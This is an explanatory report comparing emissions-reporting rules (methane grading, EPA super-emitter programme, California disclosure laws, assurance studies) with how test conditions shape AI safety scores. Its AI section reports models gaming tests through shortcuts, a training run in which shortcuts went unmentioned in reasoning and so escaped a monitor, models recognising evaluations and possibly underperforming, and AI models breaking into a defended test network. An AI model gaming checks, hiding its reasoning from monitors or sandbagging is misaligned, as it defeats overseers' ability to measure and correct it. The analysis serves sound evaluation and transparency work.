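### Grading each figure by its source

One remedy is to show readers how a company obtained each number. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, a voluntary initiative of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), sorts methane figures into five levels.

| Level | What the company reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One total for a site, region or country | Any method |
| 2 | Totals for a few broad categories, such as flaring | Any method |
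| 3 | A figure for each detailed type of source | Standard leak factors |
| 4 | A figure for each detailed type of source | Factors specific to the company's equipment, from measurement or engineering calculations |
| 5 | Level 4 figures, compared with measurements of whole sites | Both, with an explanation of any gap |

The invented company's 8,760 tonnes is a level 3 figure. To reach level 4, the company could measure a sample of its own valves. If they leaked 2 grams an hour, as the standard factor predicts, the total would still be 8,760 tonnes but would count as a level 4 figure. The ten large releases would appear only at level 5, when an aircraft surveyed whole sites and found twice as much methane as the valves could have leaked. The company would then have to look for the source of the rest.

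For its highest rating, the partnership expects members to reach levels 4 and 5 for their important assets within three years at sites they operate and within five years at joint ventures run by others. A company can therefore be a member before it measures its emissions. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reported in October 2025 that the partnership's 153 companies accounted for 42 percent of global oil and gas production. According to S&P Global, members were on track to monitor one-third of emissions from global production with real-world measurements.

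Progress since then looks limited. The UN still considers the methane data inadequate for more than half of the world's oil and gas production, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026). The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) reports that 21 percent of Australia's industry met the highest reporting standard.

Grading lets a company publish a weak figure without presenting it as a strong one. But participation is voluntary, and companies have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

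### Satellite alerts that mostly go unanswered

Outsiders can detect methane leaks without the company's cooperation, at least to begin with. UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System searches satellite observations for very large releases, partly with AI. When it finds one, UNEP alerts the government and the company responsible, free of charge. They are supposed to investigate, stop the release if they can, and tell UNEP what they did.

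Most of UNEP's methane leak alerts get no reply. Down To Earth reported that the response rate rose from 1 to 12 percent in the year to October 2025, by which time UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries. The total passed 5,000 by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) put the response rate at 13 percent a month later, so the rapid improvement seems to have stalled. UNEP wants countries to reach a response rate of 80 percent by 2030, and only ten have done so.

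A reply to a satellite methane alert doesn't mean the leak has been repaired, though New Energy World reported that higher response rates go with more action. It also reported that low rates in some countries reflect technical barriers, so a failure to reply is not always a refusal. A ministry may have nobody who can interpret a satellite image or trace the leak to a particular well. UNEP and the International Energy Agency have published a guide for such governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, which notes successful repairs in several countries.

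The releases are so large that even a few repairs can matter. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) compared the benefit of the resulting repairs to removing a year's emissions from almost 24 million cars. By November the figure was 26 million, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Both comparisons warrant some caution because UNEP runs the system and because any estimate of avoided emissions depends on a guess about how long each leak would otherwise have lasted. The same kind of guess caused trouble with forest credits.

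### The US programme with a deadline

The EPA's 2024 rules for oil and gas went further by giving operators a legal duty to respond. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* and the regulation's text, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§60.5371 What standards apply to super-emitter events?* (2024), set out the process:

1. A third party with EPA certification detects a release of at least 100 kilograms an hour, using an approved remote method such as a satellite or aircraft. It has 15 days to notify the EPA.
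2. The EPA checks the notice for gaps and errors, sends it to the operator and publishes it without the operator's name.
3. The operator must start investigating within 5 days of receiving the notice. If it has no facility within 50 metres of the coordinates, it reports that and its investigation ends. Otherwise it must look for the source, for example by reviewing maintenance and flare records or scanning the site with a gas-imaging camera.
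4. Within 15 days of receiving the notice, the operator must report what it found. If the release is continuing, the report must include a plan and a target date for ending it. The operator certifies that the report is true, and a knowingly false statement can lead to a fine or prison.
5. The EPA publishes the report and the confirmed name. If the operator misses the deadline, the EPA intends to publish the name it reasonably believes to be correct.

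Under these rules, an operator can't avoid a report by failing to look for leaks. But the delays are a weakness. The third party may take 15 days and the operator another 5, plus the EPA's review, so it could be about three weeks after the detection before anyone visits the site. A short release will have ended by then. A release that continued at 100 kilograms an hour for 20 days would have emitted 48 tonnes of methane. An operator may also report that it could not find the source, provided it certifies that it completed the required checks.

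The programme has barely operated. Marsh (2024) reported in *EPA’s Super Emitter Program* that by October 2024 no third party had applied for certification and the EPA had sent no notices. In July 2025 the EPA postponed implementation until 22 January 2027, and an EPA bulletin confirmed that the final rule kept this extension. The EPA still maintains a public map, the *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer*, for notices from before the delay.

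On 27 October 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish the programme. The proposal was published in the Federal Register on 29 October, and EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sets a comment period of at least 48 days after publication, so comments remain open until at least mid-December. EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026) lists hearings for 16 and 17 November. As of early December 2026, the programme is still in the regulations but on hold. It will restart on 22 January unless the EPA completes the repeal or postpones it again.

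### Objections to outside detection

The American Exploration & Production Council, which represents independent US drillers, told the EPA in May 2024 that the programme served "an important function", but it worried about legal risk and wanted notices to stop triggering compulsory repairs and reports. A year later, Resilience reports, the group called the programme a "significant strain on resources" with "seemingly no transparency" and recommended scrapping it or copying a voluntary EPA scheme that few companies had joined. The EPA now cites legal concerns too, and argues that operators already get timely information about large releases in other ways. Companies that fly their own surveys may get that information, but those that still rely on leak factors are less likely to.

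A notice could also name the wrong company. Wells with different owners can be close together, and ownership records may be out of date, especially after a sale. In its guidance, the EPA expects third parties to identify owners from commercial and public sources such as state databases. The EPA withholds the name at first, which gives some protection against mistakes. EPA's *How can owner/operators submit demonstrable error claims* explains that an operator can submit evidence of an error, and the public website then marks the claim as under review. The main remaining risk is to a company that doesn't answer, since the EPA may then publish its name without confirmation.

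Another objection is that an aircraft records only a snapshot, so one flight is a poor basis for calculating a single site's annual emissions. A release of 100 kilograms an hour that lasts three hours amounts to 300 kilograms, but assuming it lasted all year would give 876 tonnes. This matters less for a regional total. If each of 1,000 sites has such a release 1 percent of the time, a flight over all of them will find about ten, and the estimated total will be roughly right.

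The averaging works only if the flights take place at representative times. The Durango Herald reported that Sherwin's team had only daytime measurements and that emissions could be lower at night. Daytime measurements could overstate average emissions if most of the maintenance that vents gas happens during the day. But even if nothing leaked at night, half the team's estimate would still be about 50 percent above the official one.

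Cost is a stronger objection for small producers. The EPA classes about 783,000 of the country's 990,000 oil and gas wells as marginal, or low-producing, and argues that the 2024 rules would have forced many of them to close. It expects its October proposal to save $45 billion, but that figure includes savings from looser rules on flaring and equipment, so it doesn't show what the super-emitter programme costs. Low-producing wells generate about 6 percent of US oil and gas but roughly half of the industry's methane, according to studies cited by Resilience, so exempting them would leave out a large share of emissions. Responding to notices should cost less than surveying every well, because an operator has to investigate only when someone has detected a large release near its site.

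When companies have to report only the releases they know about, those that search least will tend to report the fewest. Event-reporting rules should therefore require companies to search regularly, disclose how they searched, and investigate credible outside reports by a deadline.

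## Reporting laws, assurance and their effect on emissions

Companies first used the GHG Protocol voluntarily, and lawmakers later based reporting requirements on it. California's main emissions law requires companies to follow the Protocol's standards, as does IFRS S2, the climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023 for countries to adopt. These requirements kept the Protocol's options, so an oil company can often choose between financial and operational control in a compulsory report, as it can in a voluntary one.

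Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required large industrial sites, generally those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year, to report their emissions to the EPA, which sets the calculation methods and publishes the results. The program counts each site's emissions in full regardless of who owns it, which removes the dispute over boundaries, but it leaves out small sites and all emissions abroad.

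### What is left of each rule

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Left optional, or cut |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) climate rule, 2024 | Never took effect; the SEC has proposed to rescind it | Scope 3, and scopes 1 and 2 for smaller companies or where not material |
| California SB 253 | First scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November; scope 3 likely unconstitutional | Assurance and a standard format in the first year |
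| California SB 261 | Blocked since November 2025 | The whole law, for now |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | In force, but much narrower | Most of the companies first covered; the move to reasonable assurance |
| IFRS S2 | Binding only where a country adopts it | Choice of boundary; assurance; some emissions linked to financial services |
| US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Repeal of most of it proposed in September 2025 and still in dispute in August 2026 | Sites below the threshold |

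The SEC dropped the scope 3 requirement from its climate disclosure rule before adopting the rule in March 2024, then put the rule on hold a month later when opponents sued. By June 2026 it had proposed to withdraw the rule, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*, and it appears not to have held a final vote since. The dispute may continue, because investor advocates question whether the reversal is lawful, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

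The EU directive would originally have covered about 50,000 companies. A deal reached in December 2025 limits it to those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. Even before the cuts, Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, doubted that the directive would achieve much without strong enforcement and complete data.

Industry has sometimes supported mandatory reporting. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the federal greenhouse gas reporting programme for most industries and suspend it for oil and gas until 2034. According to DeSmog's *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026), oil and gas companies were trying to weaken the methane rules but keep the reporting programme, which they rely on.

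California's first reports show that a new law may require little at first. SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. SB 261 requires those with revenue above $500 million to report on climate-related financial risk every two years. The court that reviewed both laws estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

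The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, moved the first SB 253 deadline from August to November 2026 while it clarified the rules. For that year it required neither a standard template nor limited assurance, according to Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). A company could submit a report it had already written for another purpose. A company that had no scope 1 or 2 data on 5 December 2024, and was not collecting any, could send a letter saying so instead of a report, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

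Some leniency makes sense in the first year of reporting, since a company can't recover fuel records it never kept. But only companies that had already measured their emissions had to publish them.

### What a reviewer does

SB 253 requires limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030. In both, an independent reviewer checks the company's figures against the method the company says it used, but the reviewer gathers more evidence for reasonable assurance.

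Suppose a retailer reports emissions of 2,700 tonnes from burning a million litres of diesel in a year, but leaves out a depot that burns another 100,000 litres. The true total is 2,970 tonnes.

For limited assurance, the reviewer mainly asks staff how they collect the data, checks some of the arithmetic and compares the result with earlier years. If a company leaves a depot out of its emissions total two years in a row, the total doesn't look unusual, and the reviewer can honestly report finding nothing to suggest a significant error.

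For reasonable assurance, the reviewer also tests the records, which takes more work and costs more. The reviewer can sample fuel invoices, compare the total with what the company paid its fuel suppliers, visit depots and check whether the company's own controls work. Comparing the total with the payments would probably reveal the missing 100,000 litres. If the inventory is fairly stated, the reviewer then gives a positive opinion saying so.

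As in the DHL example, neither level settles whether the company chose a sensible boundary.

### Whether assurance changes the figures

Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024) found in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* that companies with assured emissions reported about 9.5 percent more carbon relative to their size than companies without assurance. The obvious explanation is that reviewers find emission sources that companies miss, so unreviewed inventories understate emissions.

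Assured companies could also report higher emissions because of which companies volunteer for review. Suppose twenty companies have equal emissions, but ten count everything and ten miss a tenth. If only the careful ten hire reviewers, assured companies will report about 11 percent more than the others, even if the reviewers find no mistakes. Investors may also put more pressure on heavy emitters to have their figures checked.

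Comparing one company before and after its first review controls for lasting differences between companies. Other changes can still distort the comparison, because a company may hire a reviewer in the same year that it buys better software or adds new sites to its inventory.

The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by assigning plants at random. But every plant had an auditor, so the trial tested how to organise checking, not whether checking helps. California could provide a better test once it requires assurance, because researchers could compare companies just above and just below the $1 billion threshold.

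Restatements are harder to interpret. If a reviewer finds that a retailer left out a depot, the retailer would probably raise its past figures too, so many upward corrections soon after first reviews would suggest that reviewers are catching errors. But companies also restate after acquisitions and changes of method, and those that publish corrections may be the more careful ones.

### Whether compulsory reporting lowers emissions

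Emissions in many rich countries have been falling anyway, so a drop after a reporting law takes effect proves little. Researchers therefore compare companies that had to report with similar ones that did not:

effect of the law = change at reporting companies − change at comparison companies

If emissions fell 12 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be a cut of 8 percentage points. The method assumes that emissions would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

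In 2013 the UK began requiring UK-incorporated companies listed on a major stock exchange to publish their emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with others in Europe, using data from the EU's carbon market, which already required large industrial sites to report verified emissions. The companies covered by the UK law cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the comparison group, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

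The study's figures came from the carbon market, not the new annual reports, so a company could not produce the fall by changing how it wrote its inventory. These figures were already public before 2013, so the law seems to have worked partly by putting them where investors would see them. The UK also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generation that year, so a fall at British power stations would be weaker evidence of the law's effect than a fall elsewhere. The data also don't show whether companies moved emissions outside Europe.

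Two studies of the US federal programme found effects of similar size. One of them, *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023), estimated that sites cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the EPA published the data. Managers appear to have compared their sites with their competitors', partly because they expected future climate legislation. If so, the effect may be smaller when companies expect regulation to weaken. The programme collected no data before 2010, so it is hard to tell whether emissions at many of these sites were already falling.

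*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants required to report lowered their carbon dioxide emission rates by about 7 percent compared with plants that were not, and that the effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies. A plant that emits less per megawatt-hour can still emit as much or more in total if it generates more electricity.

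The researchers also found signs that companies owning both reporting and non-reporting plants had shifted emissions to the non-reporting ones. This could distort the record. Suppose a company has one plant that emits 30,000 tonnes and another that emits 20,000, which is below the reporting threshold. If it moves some generation from the first to the second, and the second stays below the threshold, the company's reported emissions fall even if its total emissions do not.

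| | Before (tonnes) | After (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant | 30,000 | 27,900 | −7% |
| Unreported plant | 20,000 | 22,100 | +10.5% |
| Both | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The public record would show a 7 percent cut even though the company emitted as much as before. A researcher who used the second plant as the comparison would overstate the effect further, at 17.5 percentage points, because the shifted emissions would count twice, as a fall at the first plant and a rise at the second. Yang, Muller and Liang did not find that shifting explained the whole reduction, but their result is a reason to treat 7 percent as a high estimate of the benefit.

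Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that compulsory reporting lowers emissions somewhat. An 8 percent cut equals about two years of progress at the 4.2 percent annual rate that the SBTi expects for 1.5°C. But all three studies measured gas released at industrial sites, using methods set by a regulator. They give little reason to expect the same effect on scope 3 emissions, or on scope 2, where a company can lower its market-based total by buying cheap certificates.

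### The objections over cost

Opponents of the California laws said the measures would impose massive costs on businesses (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The business groups that sued told the court that their members were already incurring "unrecoverable compliance costs", according to Climate Litigation Database's record of *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. Withdrawing the SEC rule would save public companies an estimated $7.9 billion, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*.

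That estimate covers what companies would save but leaves out what investors would lose. Public pension managers told the SEC that the disclosures contain valuable information they can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). California argued that its laws would largely standardise what many companies already publish (Mondaq, *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). This is a good reply for scopes 1 and 2, which a company can mostly calculate from its own bills, but a weaker one for scope 3, where the company may have to question thousands of suppliers.

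### The free-speech challenge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that California's climate disclosure laws forced companies to voice the state's views on climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), they also argued that investors' curiosity could not justify compelled speech and that nobody had shown the laws would cut emissions. The law firm King & Spalding reported that, at a hearing in January 2026, the Chamber added that scope 3 reporting makes companies take responsibility for other parties' emissions.

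On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, accepted part of this argument. The panel was deciding only whether to block the laws while the case continues, so it ruled on which claims were likely to succeed.

The judges treated scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech, because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. The state therefore had to show that its rule directly serves a substantial interest, a test called intermediate scrutiny. California met this test for two interests, informing investors and reducing emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies showing emission cuts of about 7 to 8 percent under compulsory reporting, the same range as in the three studies above. California failed the test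 for a third interest, preventing misleading claims, because it had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely mislead people.

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the scope 3 requirement. Under that test, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), companies would have to collect the data from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify the burden. California had also offered no evidence that scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The court suggested voluntary reporting or estimates by the state as less burdensome alternatives.

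The court's worry about accuracy is well founded, since even Alphabet has little supplier data. The court's alternatives, state estimates and voluntary reporting, are less convincing. State estimates would depend on the same industry averages, and the state would know less than the company about what the company had bought. Voluntary reporting produced the blank categories that Klaaßen and Stoll found.

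SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. To write the risk reports it requires, companies must predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court considered these contested opinions rather than facts. That distinction could matter for AI transparency laws that require risk judgements as well as test results.

The ruling makes the choice of boundary more important. If the invented oil company uses financial control, its 195 kilotonnes from Fields B and C fall into scope 3, which California can't currently require it to report. Under equity share, the same emissions would count as scope 1 and the company would have to disclose them.

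A lower court must now decide whether the scope 3 requirement can be severed from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the state will probably be unable to enforce any of the law, including the duty to report scope 1 and 2 emissions, while the case continues.

A disclosure law should specify the reporting method and the level of assurance, and cover every site to which a company could shift the reported activity. It should also keep the requirement to disclose facts about the company's own operations legally separate from requirements for forecasts and estimates about others, so that the first survives if a court strikes down the rest.

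## How test conditions change an AI safety score

A carbon law can prescribe a formula and a list of emission factors, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to run a capability evaluation. Their decisions can raise the same model's score from low to near-perfect.

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. The evaluator connects the model to a harness, which is software that passes it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. The model works until it finishes or uses up its budget, and the evaluator grades the outcome:

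score = successful runs ÷ runs counted

Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance through better tools, clearer prompts, extra training, more attempts or more computing time. Poor elicitation lowers the score without making the model safer.

### One attempt or ten

Take again the model that breaks into a test network on 20 percent of its attempts, each independent of the others. If *p* is its chance of success on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

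chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table compares this model with a weaker one that succeeds 5 percent of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

One developer could truthfully report 20 percent for the stronger model while a competitor truthfully reported 64 percent for the weaker one.

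The formula fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose a model always solves 20 of a test's 100 tasks and never solves the other 80. It scores 20 percent whether it gets one attempt or ten. A reader can't calculate the ten-attempt score from the single-attempt one, so the developer has to measure both.

Which score matters more depends on the threat. The ten-attempt score better describes the danger from an attacker who can easily keep trying, while the single-attempt score is more suitable when a failed first attempt would alert the defenders.

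### Tools, budgets and versions

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has two official scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7 percent with its standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider's own setup. OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Both results are genuine, but only the standard harness allows a fair comparison with other developers' models.

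The consulting firm Booz Allen found an even larger effect when it tested nine American and nine Chinese models on an attack against a defended network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) explains that each model issued commands one at a time without supporting software, known as a harness. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack. When Booz Allen then gave the 15th-ranked model a cheap harness, that model matched Mythos. Its developer could have cited the low rank as evidence of safety, even though an attacker could add a similar harness.

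Setting a model's output limit too low can also make it look less capable than it is. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. If half of the other runs had succeeded, counting the empty runs as failures would have lowered the score from 50 percent to 39 percent.

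A score can also depend on the exact version of the model tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If the versions were equally capable, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time. The newer version also succeeded on a second network where every earlier model had failed, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

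### The UK test of two OpenAI models

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test on a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the password belonging to the research division's main administrator.

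GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. AISI's phrase "every completed run" excludes the stopped run, which seems fair. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's score from 100 to 92 percent.

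*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out the long list of test conditions that AISI published. The right-hand column below shows each condition's probable effect on the models' success, compared with using the public version of the model to attack a real company.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Raises it |
| Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Raises it, since an attack lasting hours gives defenders time to notice |
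| AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets | Raises it, if the feature would have blocked a route the models used |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Raises it, if later updates fix a flaw the models used |
| A router error let the models reach protected services directly | Raises it, because they could skip breaking into the outer machines first |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear, since real networks have more defences and also more ways in |
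| The models had no human guidance, and AISI could have given them better tools or bigger budgets | Lowers it |

The table doesn't give the size of any effect. AISI could measure the effect of the router error by fixing it and rerunning the test. Until then, the result is strong evidence that the models can do original security research and take over a defended network from a favourable starting point, but weaker evidence about how often they would break into a particular company.

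GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not break in under these conditions, because better tools and bigger budgets could have changed its result. The two newer models already had a 100 percent success rate, so those changes could not have raised it.

A time limit would also have changed the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A 20-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs into failures, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded. The five-hour figure in the title of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, is about a third of that model's median time and presumably comes from one of its fastest runs.

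A perfect record over twelve runs doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Similarly, a short run of failures is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model with a 22 percent chance of success per attempt would fail twelve times in a row about 5 percent of the time, but it would succeed at least once in ten further attempts about 92 percent of the time.

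*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also described its network as hardened. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets, budgets and starting access may all have differed. But a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge how much protection good defences give.

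### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

A combined index can hide differences as large as those produced by test conditions. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

Epoch also tested these two models and four others on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded each result by the percentage of Epoch's requirements for human staff that it met. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...?* that none of the six models reached the standard Epoch expects of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

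This may be partly because benchmark designers favour tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Developers also sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which raises the index without an equal gain on other tasks.

Epoch's work tasks don't settle which model is better overall either, because they come from one employer and cover only a few kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and cybersecurity, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first overall but GPT-6.2 Astra ahead in robotics and building 3D experiences.

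A combined index can also hide differences between capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's combined scale and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra trailed by 164 to 167. A reader worried about AI-written malware would learn more from the software result. Safety disclosures should score each dangerous capability separately, because a gain in mathematics could otherwise offset a change in hacking ability in the combined score.

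### When the measure improves and the behaviour does not

Developers also test how models behave. One common concern is that a model will earn credit without doing the task properly, such as by changing a software test so that faulty code passes. A simple way to check is to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

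Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further result from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions increased by 26 percent. If shortcuts rose by the same percentage, a model that took 1,000 of them at the start would have changed as follows:

| Shortcuts | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |
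| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |

A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have recorded a small improvement, and one that counted words associated with shortcuts would have recorded the 61 percent fall. Both would have missed the increase. Similarly, a spending-based emissions estimate falls when a company negotiates a discount, even if its emissions stay the same.

The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer should therefore check the finished work as well, and disclose whether training could have influenced the measure it reports.

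### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites this manipulation as a warning for AI developers. A similar problem could arise with AI without anyone intending it, because a model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use when asked, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing the model's internal signals of being in a test made it misbehave more often in some cases, which is some evidence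 that recognising a test affects how models behave.

By October 2026 Google had made the issue a standard part of its reporting. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2 percent, compared with 10 percent in real use. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model believed the tests were real.

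Developers can estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives only a minimum, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A disclosure should state how the developer looked for these remarks, how often they appeared, and whether the model behaved differently when they did.

### What published reports leave out

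STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what readers need to know about a test. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, the results, how they compare with human performance, and what the developer concludes. The first version applies only to question-and-answer benchmarks and similar tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

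*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against a set of reporting criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report reached at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. No report gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, or specified which results would have changed its conclusion.

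In the o3 report, the easier version of a virology test did not show o3's improvement over an earlier model, o1, in a potentially dangerous skill. Both models scored 59 percent when they had to pick one correct answer from several. The test's creator, SecureBio, recommended a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

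The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts answered a harder version of at least one test, but it gives readers a much better idea of the risk than a small gain over the previous Gemini does.

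Reed and colleagues chose three reports that were unusually detailed for their time, and all three appeared before STREAM, so these scores don't describe the whole industry or its current practice. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon now has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing and the strength of its safeguards, though the headings don't show how many of the criteria it would meet.

STREAM also shares an old problem with carbon accounting, because it assesses how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. Two developers could meet every criterion but use different harnesses and numbers of attempts, so a reader still could not compare their scores.

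### Rules for reporting a score

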